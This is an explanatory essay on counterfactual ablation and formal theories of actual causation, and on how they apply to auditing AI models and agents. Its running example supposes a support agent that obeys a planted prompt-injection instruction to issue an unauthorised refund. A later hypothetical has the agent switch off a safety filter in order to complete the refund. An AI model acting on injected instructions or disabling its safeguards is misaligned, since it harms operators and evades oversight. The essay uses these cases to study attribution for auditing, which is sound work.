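# Counterfactual ablation as evidence of causal responsibility in AI oversight

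## What an ablation test is and what it is asked to show

Counterfactual ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a process contributed to an outcome. An investigator removes or replaces the part, reruns the process and checks whether the outcome changes. Courts have long reasoned the same way with the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers also call it the *sine qua non* test, according to Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility*. People who oversee AI systems now apply the method to training examples, neural network components, the steps an AI agent takes and lines of a prompt. They often treat the result as evidence of causal responsibility, meaning the part's share in bringing about the outcome.

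Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a typical case. A customer-support agent, a language model that acts through software tools, receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. An auditor with the complete log then wants to know which step caused the refund. Although the tool call moved the money, Shah points out that it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier. To investigate further, the auditor can delete a step, let the agent continue from that point and see whether it issues the refund again.

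Write Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the wrong refund goes out and Y = 0 if it does not. The leave-one-out effect of part i is the outcome with everything present minus the outcome with that part removed:

Δ(i) = Y(all parts) − Y(without i)

An effect of 1 means that removing the part stopped the refund, and an effect of 0 means that the refund went out anyway. The effect is negative when the part had been preventing a bad outcome. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of work on agent runs, gives the same formula with the usefulness of the run in place of Y.

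Both terms of the subtraction have to be averages over repeated runs, because the same agent may decide differently on a second try and two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the leave-one-out score as an expectation over the randomness of training. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, take a similar precaution with agents that have failed a task. They restore the state before a chosen step, substitute a corrected action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract that success rate from the first. This avoids crediting the correction when the agent would have recovered on a second attempt anyway.

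### One subtraction in four tasks

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its inputs, training data or components have been using the same few techniques in separate literatures. Removal is the most direct of these techniques, and the paper traces its use on training data to a 1982 statistics text. Reward design and agent auditing also fit this pattern.

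| Task | What the investigator removes | What runs again | What the investigator measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The activity of a component, such as a neuron or an attention head | The network, on the same input | Change in the output, such as the preference for one word over another |
| Data attribution | An example in the training set | Training | Change in the trained model's behaviour on a chosen query |
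| Reward design | A step, or one agent's contribution to joint work | The rest of the work on the same problem | Change in the reward |
| Audit of agent behaviour | An action, a message or a tool result in a recorded run | The run from that point on | Change in success or harm |

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example for the first row. A language model given "The manager" should continue with "is" rather than "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The managers", stores one component's activation (its numerical output), and inserts it into a run on "The manager". If the model's preference shifts towards "are", the component affected the choice of verb.

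The third row refers to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), in which Li, Tian and colleagues train a pair of models, a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that produces the answer. They remove the Thinker by having the Solver answer from the problem alone, and credit the Thinker with the difference in reward. They define no matching credit for the Solver, because removing it leaves no answer to score. The subtraction works only if the process still produces an outcome without the removed part.

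The last three columns of the table closely match a formal definition by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. Under this definition, the influence of a training example is undefined until someone specifies the intervention, the training process that follows it and the behaviour to measure. They showed that this matters using a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the effects accurately without the usual approximations. The ranking of training examples differed depending on whether they deleted an example or gave it extra weight. Switching the measured behaviour from the model's loss on a query (roughly, its error) to the raw score it gave an answer also changed the ranking. Two teams can therefore disagree about which example mattered most without either having made a mistake. The same can happen if they choose different replacement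 values, meaning whatever they put in place of the removed part.

### Why running it again beats reading the log

An auditor can avoid the expense of re-running an agent by relying on the full record of what happened, but the record only shows what occurred together, and parts that did nothing can be present at every failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, encountered this problem in a collection of 24,000 agent runs built for safety testing. In 84.9% of the successful attacks that they could classify, the malicious text had reached the agent in a response from an online service, which makes service responses look like the dangerous route. But the designers of the collection had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between service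 responses and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show that either route was worse.

Human or model judges who read logs can have a related problem. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that a judge who always names the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, which score answers against labels. On failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm, the same strategy does about as well as chance. Some of the apparent diagnosis on those benchmarks may therefore be a habit of naming the last step.

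Inside a network, the equivalent of reading the log is finding a correlation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suppose that the activations at one layer of a model predict well which requests it refuses. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer causes it, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and watching the refusals change rules out that explanation. Even then, Joshi and colleagues limit the conclusion to the conditions of the test. They say the experiment does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it would hold up against new attacks.

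A structural causal model is the standard way to make the reasoning exact. It is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) models a forest fire with three variables: L for lightning, MD for a match dropped by an arsonist and FF for the fire. Each equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In a dry forest, where either source is enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is FF = min(L, MD).

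Suppose lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match and the forest burns. The record is L = 1, MD = 1, FF = 1 in both forests, so we can't tell them apart from the record alone. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we set MD to 0, keep L at 1 and solve again, the wet forest gives FF = 0, so the match has a leave-one-out effect of 1. The dry forest still gives FF = 1, so the effect there is 0.

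Unlike correlations, the equations also have a direction. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. Whether the match is lit helps determine whether there is a fire, but if a volcano starts the fire instead, nothing follows about whether the match is lit.

Economists and doctors usually have to guess at the equations, but an AI system is easier to study because its mechanism can be run directly. Mueller describes a neural network as a complete causal graph, which accounts for how any input becomes an output. Shah treats an agent's run as a structural causal model in which the language model serves as the equation for each action. Nobody has to write the equation down, because the auditor can change a step and let the model compute the rest. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope, since rewinding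 the log does not reverse a refund that has already reached a bank account.

### Three questions for one number

A leave-one-out effect answers the question of difference-making: would the outcome have changed without this part? Investigators often want to know something else.

One such question is whether the part caused the outcome on this occasion, which philosophers call actual causation or token causation. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) separates claims about particular events, such as "the drought caused the famine", from claims about influence, such as how much watering affects a plant's height. A structural model by itself describes only influence. In an example from *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Suzy and Billy each hold a rock, either rock would break a window if thrown, and only Suzy throws. The model has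 an arrow from Billy's throw to the window because his throw could have broken it, even though he did not throw. Identifying the actual cause requires the equations, the facts about what happened, and a rule for combining them. The but-for test is the natural candidate for that rule, and it gives the right answer here because the window would not have broken without Suzy's throw. It fails when a second cause was also sufficient (overdetermination) or when a backup would have produced the outcome anyway (preemption).

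The two questions differ more in data attribution. *GUDA* (2026), a method for tracing the output of image generators to groups of training data, compares a model trained with a group to a model trained without it. The paper uses "counterfactual" to mean this comparison between models, and explicitly not a claim about a single case in a structural causal model. A drop in a picture's likelihood when the group is left out shows that the group made the picture more probable, but not that the group produced it.

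The remaining question is whether the part is responsible in the sense that matters to a regulator or an insurer. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) counts an agent as morally responsible for an outcome only if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. Blame requires more. An ablation bears only on the causal condition. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) present a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots that reports duty, breach, causation and harm as four separate findings. It can report that a party broke a rule but that the breach did not change the outcome. An auditor who had only the leave-one-out effect would see zero in that case and might mistakenly conclude that the party had done nothing wrong.

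A score's name can obscure whether it identifies a possible repair or the step responsible for a failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) computes a Causal Responsibility Score for each step of a failed run. A language model proposes several small corrections to the step, the system re-executes what follows, and the step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success. This is a sensible way to look for a repair, but an early step can score 1 because a well-chosen replacement would have prevented a mistake the agent made much later, and it is odd to call the early step responsible for that mistake. Canale and Soulis use a similar test but claim only that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may or may not target the earliest cause of the failure.

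### The two ways to be wrong

An auditor who treats the leave-one-out effect as a direct measure of causal responsibility can make two errors, and both can occur in the refund case. The first is to miss a cause. Suppose the auditor deletes the step in which the agent decided to refund. The agent can still see the planted message, so it reads the instruction again, reaches the same decision and issues the refund. The effect is 0, so the deleted step looks irrelevant even though it led to the refund in the original run.

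Suppose the auditor restores that step and deletes the order lookup instead. Without an order number the refund tool rejects the call, no money moves, and the effect is 1. But a well-behaved agent would have done the same lookup for any customer, so the test has flagged a step that was not at fault. An auditor who acts on this result may restrict a lookup tool that works correctly, while the next planted message gets through as easily as the first.

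More re-runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they would not correct either result. An agent that reliably falls for the message will keep falling for it, and the refund tool will keep rejecting calls that have no order number.

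## When removing a real cause changes nothing

Philosophers defined causes by what would have happened without them long before anyone could rerun a process to check. In 1748 David Hume described a cause as an object followed by another where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as a restatement of a different idea, that a cause is an event of a kind regularly followed by events of another kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he never explored the counterfactual version, and later empiricists avoided it because it was unclear what could make a claim true when it describes a past that never happened.

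In 1973, David Lewis proposed a theory of when counterfactual statements are true. He compared the actual world with possible worlds, meaning complete alternative ways for things to have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Closer worlds match the actual one better in their laws and in particular facts. Lewis then defined causal dependence for two events that both occurred. Event e depends causally on event c if e would not have occurred without c, which is the but-for test.

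Lewis attached two conditions that also apply to ablations. First, the cause and effect must be distinct events. Saying "hello" did not cause you to say it loudly, even though you would not have said it loudly if you had not said it. In the same way, deleting a paragraph from an agent's answer changes the answer without showing that the paragraph caused anything. Second, the past must stay as it was until about the time of the supposed cause. Otherwise we could reason that if a barometer had not dropped, the air pressure must have stayed high and there would have been no storm, and so conclude that the barometer caused the storm. An investigator who restores an agent's state from just before a step and changes only that step meets this second condition.

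In 1986 Lewis extended the definition to processes that involve chance. Suppose a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks in ten minutes. Someone turns a dial to lower the number of clicks needed, and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded anyway, so we can say only that an explosion would have been much less likely if no one had turned the dial. Lewis counted that as dependence too, and investigators measure this kind of dependence when they average over repeated runs.

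In Lewis's theory, counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, but an event can also cause something that would have happened without it.

### Two fires and two rocks

In Halpern's dry forest, an example of overdetermination, lightning and a match are each enough to start the fire. The fire starts even if one of them is removed, so both have a leave-one-out effect of 0, although nothing else in the model could have started it. Lewis declined to judge theories by such cases because he thought they did not elicit clear judgements. Beckers disagrees, and uses an example from the work on moral responsibility in which two snipers' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Beckers considers each sniper clearly responsible even though neither could have prevented the death.

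People have firmer opinions about preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so her leave-one-out effect is 0. Billy's is also 0, so the test can't distinguish the throw that broke the bottle from the one that hit nothing.

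This is late preemption, because Billy's rock is still in the air when Suzy's hits its target. In early preemption, the backup stops before the effect occurs. For example, assassins A and B both aim at a dictator, and B decides not to fire after seeing A pull the trigger. The refund agent fits this pattern, because its second decision was a backup that occurred only when the auditor deleted the first.

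Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, point out that writers distinguish early from late preemption in different ways. Some call preemption late when the effect itself cuts off the backup, others when nothing interrupts the backup but it never finishes. The difference between preemption and overdetermination can also be small. If two forest fires reach a house together and either would destroy it, the destruction has two causes. If one fire burns the house down just before the other arrives, Sarmiento and colleagues classify the case as late preemption. In both cases, an investigator who removes one fire at a time measures no effect from either.

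### Lewis's repairs

Lewis's 1973 theory handles early preemption by counting c as a cause of e if a chain of actual events leads from c to e, with each event depending on the one before. The dictator's death does not depend on A taking aim, since B would have fired instead. But A's bullet in mid-flight depends on A taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has given up by the time the bullet is in the air. No similar chain leads from B to the death.

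This doesn't work for Suzy. Her rock's flight depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock, because Billy's is right behind it. This is true at every moment of the flight, so no chain of dependence runs from her throw to the shattering.

One possible answer is to describe the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a different way, so that particular shattering did depend on her. Lewis rejected this answer because it produces too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time and manner of the death, so it counts as a cause. An investigator faces the same choice when deciding what to measure. Nearly every earlier step may affect the exact wording of an agent's output, but a real cause can score 0 if the investigator measures only whether the refund went out.

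In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed another solution, called quasi-dependence. If Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy is not there, the shattering depends on her throw. Since the process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both situations, Lewis proposed counting it as causal in both. In practice, this means testing a part with its backups removed.

Jonathan Schaffer's "trumping" cases challenge this solution. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher rank, so the major's order is the cause. But the soldiers also hear the sergeant's order, and would have obeyed it if the major had been silent. On the quasi-dependence account, the sergeant's order is therefore also a cause.

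In 2000, Lewis expanded the question of whether the effect would have occurred to include when and how. An event c influences an event e if a range of slightly different versions of c would have led to different versions of e, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown sooner, the bottle would have broken differently, but small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Likewise, the soldiers would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had.

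If Billy had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the shattering would have been different. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, so his theory needs some measure of how large a change can be. The theory also brings back the old problem of counting too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, so the theory counts it as a cause of the fire, but most people would call it a cause only of the delay.

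Ned Hall argued in 2004 that no single definition could succeed, because the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another through a connected process. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. Dependence can also occur without production. Suppose Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot her down. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but no connected process runs from his guns to the target.

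On Hall's view, an ablation measures dependence, so concluding from a zero effect that a part did nothing is a further claim, about production. Hall's distinction doesn't include a procedure for detecting production. One possible procedure, drawn from structural causal models, is to remove the part while controlling what else can change.

### Holding part of the story fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and an updated version in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Under the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

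- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, and some alternative setting x′, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, and any single event that passes it is a cause. A variable in W is a witness because holding it at its actual value keeps it from compensating for the removal. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

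The bottle needs a model that includes which rock hit. Let ST and BT stand for the throws by Suzy and Billy, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering:

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

Both children threw, so ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we set ST to 0 and let everything else respond, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. If we instead set ST to 0 but hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and BS = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The two throws together are not a cause either, since Suzy's throw meets the conditions alone and AC3 rules out the larger set.

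If BH is held at 0, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and does not hit it, which is strange. Halpern justifies this by appealing to how people argue about the case. We blame Suzy because her rock in fact hit the bottle and Billy's did not. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. If the auditor deletes the agent's original decision and holds fixed that it made no second one, no refund goes out, so the original decision was a cause.

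In the dry forest, holding a variable fixed doesn't help. If we set L to 0, the forest burns whether we leave MD alone or hold it at 1, and the same is true if we swap L and MD. Only setting both to 0 prevents the fire, so under the modified definition the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

The 2001 and 2005 versions instead count the lightning and the match as separate causes. They allow W to take values that it did not actually have, so we may suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match. Whether there is a fire then depends on the lightning. The same reasoning applies to the match. Allowing such suppositions would also make Billy's throw a cause, since he would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. To prevent this, the earlier versions require that, with X at its actual value and W at its supposed value, the outcome still happens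 even if we return any of the other variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because, if we suppose that Suzy does not throw and return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

Writers often blur the difference between a cause and part of one. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) imagine two arsonists who drop matches in a forest where one match is enough, and call each of them an actual cause. That is correct under the earlier definitions, but under the modified one each arsonist is only part of a cause. Beckers explicitly counts any member of a joint cause as a cause, and notes that Halpern repeatedly suggests doing so. The distinction is still useful to an investigator, because removing only part of a cause would not have prevented the outcome.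 In the wet forest, where a fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a cause by itself, and removing either would have prevented the fire.

Halpern's restriction to actual values also removes some odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under the earlier definitions, B's two voters are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to C as well. Under the modified definition, those eight have to keep their actual votes, and B's voters are not causes.

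### What the witness costs

A witness is available only if the model contains the right variable. If we leave out SH and BH, the bottle breaks whenever either child throws, which is the same equation as for the dry forest. We then cannot discover that Suzy's rock was the one that hit by removing only throws, whether one at a time or both together.

Adding variables can change the answer for the forest as well. Halpern considers a model that records whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. If "lightning alone" and "match alone" are held at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire. That makes the lightning a full cause, and the same test makes the match one too. If the model records only "match alone", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a strength, because including a mechanism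 in the model shows that we care about it. But it also gives whoever chooses the variables a great deal of influence over the conclusion. Two auditors who log different intermediate events could reach opposite conclusions about the same fire.

Holding things fixed can also make something count as a cause when it isn't one. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would still have survived, so the antidote fails the but-for test, which seems right. But if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. Halpern replies that we should disregard witnesses that require a much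 less normal world than the actual one, such as a world where the assassin adds the poison without the antidote, contrary to the story. But an accurate rock that doesn't hit the bottle is not very normal either, so the result depends on a judgement about which departures from normality to tolerate.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a witness helps to explain an automated decision. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and the bank turns her down. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Both but-for tests therefore give a null result. But Alice did not fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If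 we hold that fact fixed as the witness and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender was therefore the cause, and her credit played no role.

The search for a witness can be slow, because the number of sets to try grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the exhaustive search by testing for a dependence under witnesses drawn at random from a distribution and averaging the results. Under certain conditions, the exact average over the distribution is positive if and only if the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, but a finite sample can miss a rare witness.

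### Sufficiency instead of removal

In law, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already proposed a different account in 1959, in which a cause belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Richard Wright developed the idea for tort law in 1985 as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without it.

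The NESS test requires a cause to be necessary only within its own sufficient set, even if another sufficient set was also present. Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity of the but-for test. The lightning in the dry forest was sufficient for the fire without the match, and the match was sufficient without the lightning, so each is a full cause under NESS, though not under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

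*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) translates the test into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's equation guarantees it whatever values the other variables take. An event is a direct NESS cause if it is a necessary element of such a set, and a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the effect. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of the bottle shattering because the throw is sufficient for her rock to hit, and the hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter. Billy's throw starts no such chain because his rock never hit anything. NESS therefore gives the expected answer without our having to suppose what Billy would have done.

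Pearl objected that logical necessity and sufficiency cannot capture causation, because logic has no direction. Wright answered that he meant causal sufficiency, in which the conditions of a causal law bring about its result and not the other way round. Beckers concludes that the two largely agree, since structural equations have the same kind of direction.

A more serious problem appears when Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Her not throwing is sufficient for her rock not to hit. Her rock not hitting and Billy's throw are together sufficient for his rock to hit, but his throw alone is not. His hit is sufficient for the shattering. Each link in this chain is a case of direct NESS causation, so Suzy's *failure* to throw counts as a cause of the broken bottle, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

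Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, also requires that the event make a difference to how the effect comes about. The event must be a NESS cause along some path of variables, and it must have an alternative value that would not have been a NESS cause of the same effect along that path or any part of it. When Suzy throws, the path runs through the variable for her rock's hit. If she had not thrown, the path would also have run through the variable for Billy's hit, which is not on the original path, so her throw is a cause. When she does not throw, the path runs through both hit variables. Throwing would have been a NESS cause of the bottle breaking along part of that path, so her failure to throw is not a cause.

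*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) is another attempt to formalise Wright's test, in which a cause is always a single event. Halpern showed that this version matches the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples. Beckers objects that it can miss even a but-for cause. If a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead, Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause.

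An investigator can also test for sufficiency by starting with almost nothing and adding parts until the outcome appears, rather than removing one part from a complete process. Elimelech and colleagues do this with a simulated self-driving car that crashes on a track with obstacles. They look for a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the others are gone. If either of two obstacles would have been enough to cause the crash, this search can identify each as an explanation, whereas removing them one at a time would identify neither.

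### Where the definitions part company

All of these definitions except the but-for test count Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause. They disagree about less familiar cases, and two of those cases affect how much to trust a verdict.

The first concerns a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Nobody thinks that A's loading the gun caused the death, but under the 2001 definition it did, which is why Halpern and Pearl updated the definition. In Beckers's version, C shoots only because B did not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Changing either fact alone would not have saved him, so under the modified definition A's loading and B's failure to shoot are jointly a cause. Under NESS and CNESS, A's loading is not a cause, because a loaded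 gun helps to make a sufficient set only if someone fires it.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) presents a case against both approaches. Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Julie could have given any amount. Because Julie's dose was enough without Jane's, Jane is not a cause under NESS, and under the modified definition she is not even part of one. Dyrkolbotn thinks she plainly contributed, and this would be harder to doubt if she had given 99% of a lethal dose.

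The result also depends on what Julie might have done instead. Suppose her only alternative was to give half a dose. With Jane's half added, Bob would still have died, but he would have lived if Jane had given nothing. Jane now counts as part of the cause, although both women did exactly what they did before. Similarly, the replacement value in an ablation can determine what counts as a cause.

Halpern discusses a similar case in which two companies pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear and that the law would typically hold the smaller company liable too. To address this, Halpern suggests a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company knew.

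| Definition | Lightning in the dry forest | Suzy's throw | Suzy's failure to throw, when Billy breaks the bottle | Loading B's gun, when C shoots only because B did not | Jane's half dose, when Julie could have given any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
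| Halpern-Pearl, modified | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) worry that this field keeps fitting definitions of causation to known examples and revising them when someone finds a new counterexample. They argue that a definition developed this way can't be trusted far beyond the examples that shaped it, most of which have a handful of variables with two values each. That is a particular concern for neural networks, where people have few intuitions to check an answer against.

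### What a null result still establishes

One argument for the plain but-for test is that any part that passes it is also a cause under every other definition in the table. Dyrkolbotn thinks the test misses some causes, but finds it hard to see how it could be wrong about the ones it identifies. Whether a part that passes deserves any blame is a separate question.

The null results are also defensible if we read them literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2021 paper by Northcott that argues that preemption does not refute the view that causation is simply counterfactual dependence. But we can defend the null results without accepting that view. Whatever "cause" means, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and we can establish this without choosing a witness or deciding which imaginary worlds are normal. The refund agent's null result is true in the same way.

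It would be wrong to conclude that the decision played no part in the refund, or that Suzy did not break the bottle. But the literal reading is the useful one for someone who wants to protect the next bottle. Stopping Suzy will not help while Billy is still throwing, regardless of whose rock hit the last one.

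## When removal changes the outcome but the part is not to blame

The refund agent's order lookup passes the but-for test, and so do the refund tool, the network connection and the customer's account. Anything the outcome depended on will pass, including many parts that worked correctly.

### Oxygen and the match

A fire needs both a match and oxygen, so its equation has the same form as the one for the wet forest. Removing either prevents the fire, and nothing in the equation distinguishes them. Yet people say the match caused the fire and treat the oxygen as an enabling condition, something the fire needed but that nobody would normally call its cause. Hart and Honoré relied on this distinction in their work on causation in the law.

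Many philosophers have considered it a mistake to single out one condition as the cause. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call one of them the cause. Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss it. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that it is useful. A student who fails a test could have avoided the grade if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had weakened or if she had drunk less the night before. All three claims may be true, but only the last suggests something to do differently. On their account, the equations identify everything we could change to prevent an outcome, and what we call a cause tends to be what we should change.

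Knobe and Fraser tested how rules affect this choice. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. If either had left a pen, there would have been no problem. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) also reports a weaker result from a replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professor's average was 4.05, almost exactly neutral, and the assistant's was 2.51. When the rules allowed both to take pens, the professor's average was 3.0 and the assistant's was 3.53.

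Halpern and Hitchcock turn the idea into a formal rule. They rank possible worlds by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean usual, permitted or working as designed. A part counts as a cause only if the world in which its removal prevents the outcome is at least as normal as the actual world. If several parts qualify, the best cause is the one whose removal gives the most normal world. Lighting a match can therefore count as a cause of a fire while the oxygen does not, because a world where nobody lit the match is quite normal and a world without oxygen is not. In a laboratory chamber that usually has no oxygen, the ranking changes and the oxygen can count as a cause.

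The rule also gives a sensible result for the refund. A run without the planted instruction is more normal than the one that happened, and a run without an order lookup is less normal, so the instruction is a cause and the lookup is an enabling condition.

One objection is that this makes causation depend on opinions about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this for actual causation, but they maintain that the equations are objective and that people can argue for and against a choice of defaults. A greater danger for oversight is that an unsafe practice can be routine. If a company lets its agents act on unverified messages every day, the rule may classify that practice as an enabling condition, even though changing it would prevent more harm than catching one attacker. The normality ranking would then fail to identify what the company should change.

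Missing safeguards raise a similar problem. When a homeowner is away and her flowers die in hot weather, they would have lived if any one of her neighbours had watered them. Likewise, every missing filter that would have blocked the refund passes the but-for test, including filters nobody had thought of. One answer, which Halpern and Hitchcock attribute to McGrath, is that a failure to act is a cause only if the person was supposed to act. To single out one omission, an investigator needs a standard that existed before the failure, such as a promise or a security policy. A rule like "don't cause problems" won't work, because we can't tell whether anyone broke it until we have decided what caused the problem.

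### Why dependence does not chain

Investigators often work backwards through a log, asking what led to the harm, then what led to that. Ned Hall's example of a boulder and a hiker shows how this can go wrong. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let B, D and S stand for the boulder rolling, the hiker ducking and the hiker surviving:

D = B

S = max(1 − B, D)

The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and once the boulder was coming, she would not have survived without ducking. Each link passes the but-for test. But if we remove the boulder and solve both equations again, D = 0 and S = 1, so she survives without ducking. Her survival does not depend on the boulder, because the boulder created the danger as well as prompting her to duck.

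Lewis's 1973 theory relies on chains of dependence, so it has to count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. Lewis defended transitivity, the view that a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect, and Christopher Hitchcock argued against it. Hall thinks transitivity holds for production but not for dependence. An ablation measures dependence, so a series of successful ablations along a log does not establish that the first step affected the last.

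Suppose the refund company installs a filter to block suspicious refunds. The agent finds the filter, switches it off and issues the wrong refund. The refund depended on the agent switching off the filter, which depended on the filter being there. An auditor who only traces these two steps would identify the company's own safeguard as the origin of the harm. But if the auditor removes the filter and reruns everything to the end, the refund still goes out.

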